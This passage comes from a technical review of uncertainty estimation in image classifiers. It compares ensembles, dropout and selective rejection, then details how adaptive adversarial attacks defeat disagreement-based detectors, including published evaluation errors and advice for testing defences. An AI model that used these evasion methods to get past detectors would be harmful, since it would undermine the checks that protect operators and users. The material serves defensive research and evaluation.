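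*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an extreme example from 15 language models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often produced a different answer.

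Agreement can also be unreliable when conditions change. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) tested three classifiers on machinery running under a condition absent from the training data. The error rate was 72.9% when exactly two of the three agreed and 28.7% when all three did, so disagreement was a clear warning, but few operators could accept even the unanimous answers. Once the paper accounted for its other uncertainty scores, however, disagreement had almost no correlation with error (0.017).

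*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out the general case for models that judge other models' answers. In the notation above, with J models and no dropout, the expected variance among their scores is

(1 − 1/J) Var(s),

while the expected squared error of their average is

Var(d) + Var(s)/J.

The shared error d is missing from the first formula. With five models, if Var(d) is 0.04 and Var(s) is 0.01, the disagreement is 0.008 and the squared error of their average is 0.042. If Var(d) is 0 and Var(s) is 0.05, the disagreement is 0.04 and the squared error is 0.01. The models disagree five times as much in the second case, but the squared error of their average is about a quarter as large. Detecting a shared error requires comparing the scores with an outside reference, such as correct labels, or making further assumptions.

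Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question whether disagreement among networks measures a lack of data. They studied random-feature models, which resemble networks in which only the last layer is trained, and gave each model more features than there were training examples. They proved that the average of infinitely many such models equals a single, infinitely wide model trained on the same data. The variance among the small models is therefore the expected squared distance between their predictions and the wide model's. It is large where a bigger model would predict something different, which need not be where training data are scarce. If small and large models would all classify a bicycle as a horse, the ensemble shows no disagreement.

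The proof covers a simplified model that predicts numbers, but experiments on real networks suggest the same conclusion. Dern and his co-authors cite work by Abe's group in which an ensemble's predictions closely tracked those of a single larger network, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. For example, the ensemble might be four 18-layer networks and the larger network one that is four times as wide. An operator with the resources for four networks should therefore also consider training one bigger network.

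### Averaging the outputs or measuring disagreement

The outputs of an ensemble or of dropout passes can be averaged or checked for disagreement. The usual method for selective prediction, which Rabanser describes, averages them and rejects an input if the largest averaged probability is too low.

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) compared the two. They trained five 50-layer networks on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs and tested them on nine collections of other images, including medical pictures and random noise. The table gives the average detection rate at a 5% false rejection rate. Energy, in the third row, is −ln Σ exp(logit), which is high when all of a network's logits are low.

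| Score | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 33% | 36% |
| Entropy | 38% | 42% |
| Energy | 52% | 57% |
| Mutual information | – | 21% |

The five networks beat one network on every score that both can use, but their disagreement did worse than a single network's softmax confidence. The ensemble's predictive entropy, shown in the entropy row, is its expected entropy plus the mutual information, which measures disagreement. Xia and Bouganis also tried the expected entropy alone. It detected 43%, and adding disagreement to it made no useful difference.

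They explain that networks can't disagree strongly unless each is fairly confident. Suppose two networks give an unfamiliar picture the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). They predict different labels, but the mutual information is only 0.007 nats. Now suppose they give a slightly difficult photo of a cat (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). Both predict "cat", yet the mutual information is 0.078 nats, more than ten times as high. The entropy of the averaged probabilities ranks the two pictures correctly, at 1.10 nats for the unfamiliar one and 0.69 for the cat.

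Mutual information did best on one of the nine collections, ImageNet-O, whose creators chose images that a trained network labels with high confidence. Disagreement is thus most useful when the single networks are confidently wrong. Xia and Bouganis propose a simpler reason that ensembles help on the other collections: each network misses some unfamiliar images, but the networks miss different ones, so averaging their scores cancels some of the misses.

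Medical results from 2026 agree. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks to separate benign from malignant nodules in 5,000 images. They measured the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage:

| Score | Average selective risk |
|---|---|
| Mutual information, five networks | 4.5% |
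| Variance, five networks | 3.6% |
| Softmax confidence, one network | 3.2% |
| Softmax confidence, average of five networks | 3.1% |

Disagreement among five networks ranked errors worse than a single network's softmax confidence. Averaging the five networks' confidence helped only slightly. The team still used mutual information, a measure of disagreement, as its main score because disagreement was the subject of its study. Averaged confidence also beat mutual information in dropout tests by Jaeger's group, so averaging seems the better default for both dropout and separately trained networks.

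### Recent benchmarks

In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) tested a vision transformer on ImageNet, using an ensemble of three. They also tested a smaller network that labels every pixel of a driving scene, using ten dropout passes or an ensemble of four. The table combines their results with those of Zamyatin's group, who used four passes or four networks.

| Test | Measure | One pass | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
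|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | AUROC | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | Detection at 5% false rejections | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| ImageNet against very different images | AUROC | 0.908 | – | 0.921 |
| ImageNet against similar images | AUROC | 0.780 | – | 0.788 |
| ImageNet | Selective risk at 80% coverage | 9.8% | – | 8.5% |
| Driving scenes, unfamiliar objects | AUROC | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.840 |
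| Driving scenes | Selective risk at 80% coverage | 1.20% | 1.72% | 0.93% |

The ensemble is best in every row, although some of the gains are small. Dropout is less consistent. On driving scenes, it improved the detection of unfamiliar objects but made the accepted answers less accurate. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than a single pass, but Zamyatin and colleagues ran only four passes and switched dropout on only after training, which may have hurt its results.

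Other studies show that the ranking of these methods can change with the task. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) studies brain-computer interfaces that classify brain signals from people imagining movement. Dropout detected unfamiliar signals better than deep ensembles did, and the ensembles were not significantly better than softmax confidence. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), rejecting inputs with high dropout entropy gave about 98% accuracy on brain scans at 95% coverage, after a confidence output that needed less computation had failed.

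A specially designed network can also match an ensemble in one pass. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes MoDEX, a network that combines several "expert" opinions inside a single model. On CIFAR-10, it was nearly as good as an ensemble of five networks at finding errors (99.2 against 99.3, where 100 is perfect) and clearly better at detecting images of house numbers (91.6 against 84.8).

### Identifying crystals under a microscope

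An older study, *Leveraging Uncertainty from Deep Learning for Trustworthy Materials Discovery Workflows* (Zhang, Kailkhura and Han, 2020), found a larger advantage for ensembles. It used nearly 60,000 electron-microscope images of crystals of the explosive TATB. The network had to identify which of 30 lots the crystals came from, each made under different conditions. The researchers compared one network, 16 dropout passes and 16 separately trained networks, and rejected images with high predictive entropy.

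At 90% coverage, the ensemble's error rate was about 1.5%, compared with 3.5% for both dropout and softmax confidence. Part of this gap existed before any images were rejected, since the ensemble mislabelled 4.7% of all images, the single network 7.7% and dropout 7.9%. Rejection cut the ensemble's error rate by about two-thirds and the other two by a little over half. A perfect ranking would have eliminated all errors for all three at this coverage.

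They also tested three kinds of unfamiliar image. For crystals from new manufacturing processes, all three methods had an AUROC above 0.7. The second kind came from the same microscope after its filament was replaced. Accuracy on one lot fell by 13 to 19 percentage points, and only the ensemble was much use at detecting the change. For the third kind, CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale, the ensemble's AUROC was close to 1, while dropout's was 0.42, worse than chance.

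### Detection with very few false alarms

These figures allow many false alarms. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, argue that users often abandon a system that rejects more than 1% of normal inputs. They therefore measured only the part of the curve below a 1% false rejection rate and rescaled it so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On this scale, 0.75 means the detector catches about half of the unfamiliar images, averaged over that range, and 0.53 means it catches about 6%.

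The paper's "dropout ensemble" consists of five networks with ten dropout passes each, and its 50 outputs are scored by mutual information. The last column gives the result after training with the paper's new method.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Deep ensemble | Dropout ensemble | New training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
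| Digits | Random noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Random noise | 0.62 | – | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Softmax confidence and the deep ensemble were close to chance in most tests, and networks trained on digits could hardly detect pure noise. The dropout ensemble, however, did well on some pairs. The comparison also puts deep ensembles at a disadvantage, because Everett and colleagues tested them by switching off dropout in networks trained partly on adversarial images, which left five outputs instead of 50.

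Disagreement beat softmax confidence here, unlike in Xia and Bouganis's experiment, possibly because the threshold was strict. An unfamiliar image counts as detected only if it looks more suspicious than 99% of clean images. Ambiguous clean images look the most suspicious by softmax confidence, but their mutual information, which measures disagreement, can stay low.

The new method trains the five networks together to become less certain as an image moves away from the training data. For each batch of images, it does the following:

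1. Compute the mutual information U(x) across the networks and masks.
2. Shift every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers U, which gives an altered image x′. The size ε is random, up to 2% of the pixel range.
3. Compute the relative change Δ = (U(x′) − U(x)) / ln K, where K is the number of classes.
4. Add the penalty 5(Δ − ε/0.02)² to the ordinary loss.

The penalty disappears only if disagreement rises in proportion to the size of the change, even though the change was designed to reduce disagreement. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar images. It raised the score in nearly every test, but not for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and the score was only 0.58 for ImageNet against another collection of real photographs. Training took 2.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.25 on CIFAR-10 and 39 instead of 14 on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 5% on CIFAR-10, 7% on ImageNet and no more than 2% elsewhere.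 The model would probably also reject more pictures with harmless noise, because the target for the largest change is ln K, the greatest possible disagreement.

### Cheaper ways to get different answers

Singh and Mishra create extra networks from one that somebody has already trained. They keep each trained weight μ and learn a width σ for it. Every run then uses the weight μ + σz, where z is a random draw from a bell curve, so nearly all draws fall within the "trust interval" μ ± 3σ. To find the widths, they minimise

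prediction loss + π₁ × (variance between runs) − π₂ × log σ

on the original training data, where π₁ and π₂ are constants. The first two terms keep the intervals narrow enough for the runs to be accurate and to agree on familiar images. The last term stops the widths from shrinking to zero, which would make all the runs identical.

Choosing the noise by hand works badly. With large random changes to the weights, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98% to about 10%. With much smaller changes, accuracy held up, but the system detected only about 45% of clothing images at a 5% false rejection rate. With learned intervals it detected 88%, compared with 73% for softmax confidence and 63% for a deep ensemble. However, Singh and Mishra limited every method to two networks or draws, which is very few for a deep ensemble. With another network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on handwritten numerals,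 the deep ensemble did better than learned intervals, at 56% compared with 52%. The draws also stay close to one trained solution, so they should share its mistakes much as dropout passes do.

BatchEnsemble stores one weight matrix W for each layer and gives every member two short lists of numbers, r and s. A member's weight matrix is W with each entry multiplied by the matching entries of r and s. Four members need 11.2 million parameters, compared with 44.7 million for four full networks. But Zamyatin's group found that the members were almost copies of each other. Their disagreement on house numbers, measured by mutual information, was 0.010, against 0.277 for separate networks, and their AUROC of 0.888 was no better than a single network's. Training took 61 minutes, not much less than the 75 minutes for the full ensemble.

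Lafage and colleagues tested Packed-Ensembles, which fit several smaller networks into one, on driving data. The Packed-Ensembles used a quarter of the full ensemble's parameters, and their selective risk at 80% coverage was 1.19%, practically the same as the single network's 1.20%. On ImageNet, Packed-Ensembles did worse than a single network.

Another option is to share most of the network and train several final layers, or heads. The heads all receive the same features, so an error in those features affects every prediction. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counters this by having the heads use different context within the image. Their predictions varied more than those of full ensembles and had higher mutual information, so disagreement can be produced without separate training.

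A developer can also save copies of a network at several points during a single training run and combine their predictions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* lists this among the methods for selective classification. It avoids extra training runs, but the system must still store and run every copy.

### What each method costs

Zamyatin's group needed 15 minutes to train one network, 18 minutes to train one with dropout and 75 minutes to train four separate networks. Dropout loses this advantage once the system is in use, because four passes through one network take about as much computation as one pass through each of four networks.

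| Method | Training | Prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | One training run | One pass per input | One set of weights |
| T dropout passes | One training run | T passes per input, or less if the passes share their early layers | One set of weights |
| M separate networks | M training runs | M passes per input | M sets of weights |

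## Does the check survive an attacker who knows about it?

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the rejection rule and tries to fool the model and pass the check at the same time. Checking whether random runs agree has often failed against such attackers. The check usually forces them to change the picture more, in one case about five times as much, but the change can still be too small to see. Some attacks pass without targeting the check, because they push the network's output so far toward the wrong label that all its runs agree.

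### Why randomness alone isn't enough

An attacker can get past the check by finding one altered picture that gets the same wrong label under almost every dropout mask. The attacker can't predict which units the next mask will switch off, but all the masks act on the same trained weights, so a change that produces the wrong label under a large sample of masks will usually produce it under the rest.

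In a rough model, the gap between the "dog" and "cat" scores varies from mask to mask along a bell curve, and the attack shifts the whole curve towards "dog". The table uses the earlier rule that at least eight of ten runs must agree.

| Average lead of "dog" over "cat" | True vote share for "dog" | Chance of passing as "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| One standard deviation | 84% | 80% |
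| Two standard deviations | 98% | 99.9% |

An attack that stops as soon as "dog" is as likely as the original label falls in the top row, where the check nearly always catches it. An attacker who knows about the check keeps changing the picture past that point. Randomness therefore forces larger changes, but pictures that would work still exist. This attacker doesn't rely on luck, unlike one who resubmits a picture until the masks happen to be favourable.

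### The dropout detector of 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the dropout detector from Feinman's group. They considered three attackers. The first does not know about the detector. The second knows everything about it, including the trained weights. The third knows how the developer trained the system but has neither the weights nor the exact training data.

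Carlini and Wagner's version of the dropout detector ran the network 30 times on each image and rejected the image if the summed variance of the class probabilities was above 0.02. On handwritten digits, it caught 96% of the images from two weak attacks and rejected fewer than 1% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner then used their own stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. This attack still didn't take the detector into account, and the detector caught 75% of the attacked digits and 95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

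The first informed attack combined the classifier and the detector in a single objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The attack was weak because the uncertainty score was on a scale that the search could not balance against its other goals. The second attack left the score out and instead searched for an image to which many copies of the network, each with its own fixed mask, would give the chosen label. If all the copies agree, the variance is low anyway. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the first result alone would have overstated the detector's robustness.

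The attack did have to change the images more than it would without a detector. The table compares the size of the change in both cases, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | 1.1 times | under 1.05 times |
| Second network that reads the inner layers | – | 1.3 times |
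| Comparison with training images in the last hidden layer | 1.9 times | no use even against unaware attacks |
| Dropout variance | 1.8 times | about 5 times |

No other detector forced an attacker to enlarge the changes to CIFAR-10 images as much. But those changes were tiny to begin with and remained invisible at five times the size. The changes to digit images came close to being noticeable.

Carlini and Wagner explain that a picture that must work for every dropout mask is about as hard to find as one that must work on a network whose weights the attacker can't see. Keeping the weights secret therefore adds little protection. When they designed attacks on one digit-recognition network and tried them on another, trained on different data, 90% still worked, and 98% did when the change to the picture was 15% larger. Even so, they called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not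 completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

### Errors in the cat and dog experiment

A year later, Smith and Gal reported the detection results on cat and dog photographs mentioned earlier. They used attacks designed only to fool the classifier, and measured how well each score ranked attacked photographs above a mixture of clean and randomly noised ones. When the attacks changed pixel values by up to 5 on a 255-point scale, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73 against a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method, 0.66 against a variant with momentum, and 0.56 against the single-step version. Predictive entropy had an AUROC below 0.1 against both multi-step attacks, because the network was more certain about attacked photographs than about unattacked ones.

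These numbers are modest, and Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence. They wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in this experiment the multi-step attack changed the label of more photographs with dropout on (90%) than with it off (76%).

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, went through the published code and found three errors:

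- **Normalisation.** Some layers of the network rescale their signals by an average and a spread, which should stay fixed after training. The code recalculated them for each batch of images. Clean, noisy and attacked photographs went through in separate batches, so the scores could depend on the batch as well as on the photograph.
- **Clipping.** The pixel values of the noisy photographs ran up to 255, but the code cut them all off at 1. The photographs became nearly identical, and the network was very certain about them. Because they counted as good inputs, the detector seemed better than it was at ranking attacked photographs above good ones.
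- **Double softmax.** The attack software expected logits and applied the softmax function to them, but the network's outputs were already probabilities. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 turn into 0.73 and 0.27 if one applies softmax again. This weakened the attack.

With the errors fixed, neither mutual information nor predictive entropy detected attacked photographs better than chance, even under the original type of attack. Feng's group then tried a stronger attack, which first fooled the network with dropout off and then lowered the uncertainty with dropout on. It cut the network's accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

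They did not recalculate the AUROC of 0.73, so there is no corrected figure. The errors concern only the photographs, so they don't affect Smith and Gal's experiments with blended digits, which showed that mutual information can tell ambiguous images from strange ones.

### Four kinds of Bayesian network under attack

Dropout might be to blame, because it only crudely approximates a Bayesian network, so Feng and colleagues tested it alongside three other ways of drawing random weights. One stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. Another, function-space variational inference, chooses its approximation based on the functions the network computes instead of the weights. The third, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, produces samples that approach the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, but it is slow and in practice can handle only small networks.

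Averaging the predictions gave no protection. Projected gradient descent with 40 steps reduced the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network's accuracy on digits from 99.3% to 0.6%. On CIFAR-10, a dropout network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 4.2%, and an ordinary network's fell from 93.5% to 4.7%.

To test whether rejection would help, Feng's group mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain 1% by predictive entropy, then the most uncertain 2%, and so on up to 99%, measuring accuracy on the remaining images each time. The average selective accuracy is the mean of these measurements. Suppose the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly. A random detector then scores 50%. The paper puts the best possible score at 87.5%, for a detector that rejects all the attacked images first, and the worst at 12.5%, for one that rejects all the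 clean images first.

Those two limits are approximate because they assume that accuracy changes linearly as the system rejects more inputs. If the system has rejected a share *r* of the inputs and all of them were attacked, its accuracy is 0.5/(1 − *r*), which is not linear. The exact limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%, so some of the scores below are closer to the lower limit than they look.

The table gives results for three attacks. The one-step and 40-step attacks target only the predicted label. The two-stage attack first causes a misclassification and then lowers the uncertainty.

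| Images | Source of randomness | One step | 40 steps | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Digits | Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Digits | Mean and deviation per weight | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| Digits | Function-space inference | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Clothing | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Clothing | Dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
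| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space inference | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Three of the one-step scores exceed the exact maximum of 84.7% because that attack leaves some images correctly labelled. Anyone who tested only with the one-step attack would conclude that all these detectors work. With 40 steps, dropout on CIFAR-10 does far worse than random rejection, so the system rejects clean images and keeps attacked ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does clearly better on digits, but 60% is weak when the same network scores almost 100% on clean images alone. On pictures of clothing, it too falls below 50%.

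Carlini and Wagner's detector caught 95% of unaware attacks on CIFAR-10, yet this attack does a lot of damage even though it ignores the uncertainty score. The difference is probably that their attack looked for the smallest change that would work, which leaves an image near the decision boundary, where the masks disagree. Projected gradient descent uses its whole allowance of pixel changes to make the error as large as possible. The 40-step attack also averaged over ten random draws at every step, so it accounted for the randomness but not the rejection rule.

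An attack that drives predictive entropy close to zero also makes the repeated predictions agree, even though entropy and vote share are different measures. If the averaged probability of "dog" is 0.99, at most 2% of the runs can give "dog" a probability of one half or less. A rule that requires nine votes out of ten would nearly always accept the picture.

### Making unfamiliar inputs look ordinary

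Feng's group also attacked the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. They mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and altered only the unfamiliar ones, to make the network less uncertain about them.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Source of randomness | Before the attack | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Digits and clothing | Dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% |
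| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | Dropout | 77.5% | 15.3% |

The last score is almost the lowest possible. If the dropout system rejected the more uncertain half of these images, it would reject nearly all the CIFAR-10 images and classify nearly all the house numbers.

How much this matters to ordinary users depends on how the system sets its threshold. Average selective accuracy assumes that the system rejects a fixed share of its inputs. For example, a review team may be able to look at only the hundred most uncertain pictures a day, so altered pictures that appear certain push ordinary ones into its queue. If the operator fixes the threshold in advance using clean inputs, the false rejection rate doesn't change, but the altered pictures get through and the system confidently labels something it was never trained to recognise.

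### Damaging the ranking without changing any labels

An attacker can also make a rejection rule useless without changing any prediction. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered images so that the model became less confident in its correct predictions and more confident in its wrong ones. They reduced any alteration that would have changed the predicted label.

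In the main experiments, the attacker could see only the target model's labels and designed the changes to the images using ten other networks. The table gives the selective risk on ImageNet, averaged over all levels of coverage. The limits on the changes use a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so 0.005 is little more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| Model and score | No attack | Limit 0.005 | Limit 0.05 |
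|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, softmax confidence | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout runs | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| VGG16, softmax confidence | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% |
| VGG16, 30 dropout runs | 8.6% | 18.9% | 26.1% |
| ResNet50, softmax confidence | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| Five ResNet50 networks, averaged | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |

Dropout reduced the damage slightly, and using 30 runs instead of 10 made no difference. The ensemble of five held up better than a single network of the same type, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones. An attacker who knew the model could do much more damage. With a limit of 0.005, nearly all of the most confident 20% of predictions from a network called EfficientNet were wrong, although its overall accuracy was still 78%.

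Galil and El-Yaniv also compared two attacks on the dropout score by an attacker who knows the model. One targeted the predictive entropy across the random runs, and the other targeted the softmax confidence of a single run with dropout switched off. Targeting the entropy did slightly more damage when the changes to the input were very small, but the simpler attack did significantly more when they were larger. An attacker may therefore be able to ignore the randomness.

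This kind of attack is hard to notice because an operator who monitors the model's error rate will find nothing unusual. Its main weakness is that the attacker needs to know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the correct answers, or that some attackers wouldn't care which predictions are right. For example, someone who wanted to ruin a lender could raise the model's confidence in every loan approval and lower it for every refusal.

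### The theoretical case for Bayesian networks

There is also a mathematical argument on the other side. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the network's error fastest. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves that under certain conditions the gradients of the networks in a Bayesian posterior cancel out.

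An example with two pixels, *x* and *y*, shows why. Suppose *y* is 0 in every training image, as the border pixels of handwritten digits nearly always are, and the right output is *x*. The functions *x* + 3*y* and *x* − 3*y* both fit the training data perfectly. An attacker can fool either one by changing *y*, but a change that raises one output lowers the other. If the posterior gives both functions the same weight, their average is *x* whatever the attacker does to *y*. The two functions also disagree more as *y* moves away from 0, as a disagreement check needs them to.

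According to the theorem, the average gradient vanishes in every direction that leads away from the data. The theorem requires an infinitely wide network, the exact posterior, and data that lie on a flat surface within the space of all possible images, like the line *y* = 0 in the example. Bortolussi's group expect it to hold approximately in less ideal cases, but they don't guarantee it. Dropout seems to fit these conditions particularly poorly. Because it stays near one solution, it might sample functions close to *x* + 3*y* and none close to *x* − 3*y*. The sampled functions would then hardly disagree, and their average would still have a steep slope in *y*.

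Bortolussi's group also report that Bayesian networks were more robust in experiments. When an attack could change each pixel of a digit image by at most 0.1, 86% of images withstood projected gradient descent with weights from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 51% with a Bayesian approximation that needs less compute, and 33% with ordinary training. Wider networks also tended to be more robust, as the theory predicts.

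Feng and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the experimental evidence. They re-ran the published code with a pixel limit of 0.3, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had a reported accuracy of 97% under attack. The attack had the double softmax error again. The networks also produced such large logits that the computer rounded many gradients to zero, so the attack had no direction to follow for those images. After they corrected the attack, the accuracy was 2%. In their own experiments, they also tried smaller pixel limits and found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks.

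The theory therefore describes an ideal that current networks don't reach. It may still explain why Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest approximation to the exact posterior, did best in the rejection tests. Feng's group tested a network with only about 100,000 parameters, so it is unknown whether that advantage would hold in a larger one.

### Later claims of successful detection

Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, look for disagreement inside the network instead of in its final answer. They run a Bayesian network several times on an image, record the values in several hidden layers, and measure how far the distribution of these values lies from that of training images with the same predicted label. A small classifier, trained on attacked images, then uses these distances to label the image as attacked or not.

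Random weights improved the detection of projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every class, compared with 0.41 to 0.73 for the same method on a network without random weights. Li's group then designed an attack against their own detector. They had noticed that the hidden values of attacked images were more spread out than those of clean ones, so the attack reduced the differences between the class scores.

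| Images | Attack | AUROC | Detection at 1% false rejections | Detection at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unaware | 0.971 | 81% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Informed | 0.893 | 0.2% | 32% |
| Digits | Unaware | 0.989 | 73% | 96% |
| Digits | Informed | 0.945 | 52% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | Unaware | 0.976 | 73% | 90% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | Informed | 0.915 | 22% | 61% |

Li and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 result "not bad", which fits its AUROC of 0.893. But if an operator can reject only 1% of clean images, the check would catch 2 attacks in 1,000. The digit and ImageNet results are better, though a more direct attack might lower them. This attack did not target the detector's actual score, which Li's group considered too difficult to differentiate.

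A more recent paper, *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), proposes raising an alarm when a network's repeated predictions vary too much. The network maps which parts of a self-driving vehicle's surroundings are visible to its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. An attacker can send false pulses that appear as points in the scene. The researchers ran the network repeatedly with dropout and added up to 150 false points. A network that had never encountered such attacks became much less certain across its map.

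Their evidence on this point is a comparison of uncertainty maps, and they did not test an attacker who places points so that the runs still agree. Hallyburton and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker can evade simple filters by making false points resemble real objects. A lidar attacker has less freedom than someone who can edit every pixel of an image, so the check might work better against lidar attacks, but that would need testing. Kalita and Singh's 2026 experiment with altered images, described earlier, included an attacker who knew about the check, and detection got worse.

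### When a higher attack cost is worth having

A check that an expert can defeat may still be useful. It stops attackers who rely on weak, ready-made attacks, and it makes others alter their pictures more. Needing a larger change matters if something else limits its size. For example, a person may glance at the picture, or the attacker may have to use a printed sticker instead of editing the file. Carlini and Wagner's changes to digits were approaching the size a person would notice, but their changes to CIFAR-10 pictures were not.

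The extra computation is a smaller obstacle for the attacker. The two-stage attack by Feng's group takes 80 steps with ten random draws each, or 800 runs of the network for one picture. The attacker needs these runs only for the pictures they choose to alter, whereas the operator has to run the network ten or more times on every picture that anyone submits.

### What a credible test must include

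A test has to include an attacker who knows the rejection rule and the trained weights. Feng's group cite a result by Tramèr, covered in the next section, that links detecting attacks to classifying attacked images correctly. They conclude that a claim of reliable detection deserves as much scrutiny as a claim of robust classification. The attack should target both the prediction averaged over random draws and the disagreement score, because the system uses both. An attack on a single draw is too weak. Feng and colleagues found that another Bayesian defence had been evaluated with single-draw attacks, and its apparent robustness vanished when they corrected the error.

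The tester also has to make sure the attack works, for example by repeatedly raising the limit on pixel changes. With no limit, an attacker could replace the cat with a real photograph of a dog, so an attack that still fails at very large limits must be faulty. Feng's group recommend watching for gradients that shrink to zero, checking for a double softmax, and keeping normalisation layers fixed while leaving dropout on. If the defence still holds, they suggest attacking a version with the random draws fixed, and then using AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

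Detectors should be tested on more than handwritten digits. The detector that compared images with training examples in the last hidden layer was one of the two hardest to beat on digits, yet on CIFAR-10 it scored 80% of attacked images as more natural than the originals. Researchers should also publish their code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because no code was available. Smith and Gal released theirs, which allowed others to find the mistakes.

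Carlini and Wagner ask for the detection rate at a false rejection rate of 1%. The most useful figure for a system that abstains is the share of attacked inputs that receive a wrong label and pass the check, with the threshold set beforehand on clean inputs. If an attack changes the label of 90% of pictures and the system rejects 80% of those, the attack succeeds on 18% of all pictures. Evaluators should report the number of runs per input and whether the masks change between submissions. If the masks change, the test should allow the attacker as many tries as the real system would.

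## Can rejection by agreement carry a guarantee?

If the randomness is noise added to the input, a vote among repeated runs can carry a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size would alter the winning label. That label may still be wrong. The changes covered by the guarantee are small compared with common attacks, and certifying a single picture can take 100,000 runs. Agreement among dropout runs has no comparable guarantee.

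### Voting on noisy copies

The method is randomized smoothing, which Lucas and colleagues tested against attackers who resubmit pictures. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for it that nobody can improve without knowing more about the network than its votes. The system answers as follows:

1. Make n copies of the picture and add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
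2. Run the network on each copy and count the labels.
3. Take the two most common labels and calculate how often a fair coin would split their votes at least this unevenly.
4. Return the leading label if that probability is at most α. Otherwise abstain.

The smoothed classifier returns the label that would win with infinitely many noisy copies of the input, so no system can run it exactly. The test in step 4 limits the probability of returning any other label to α.

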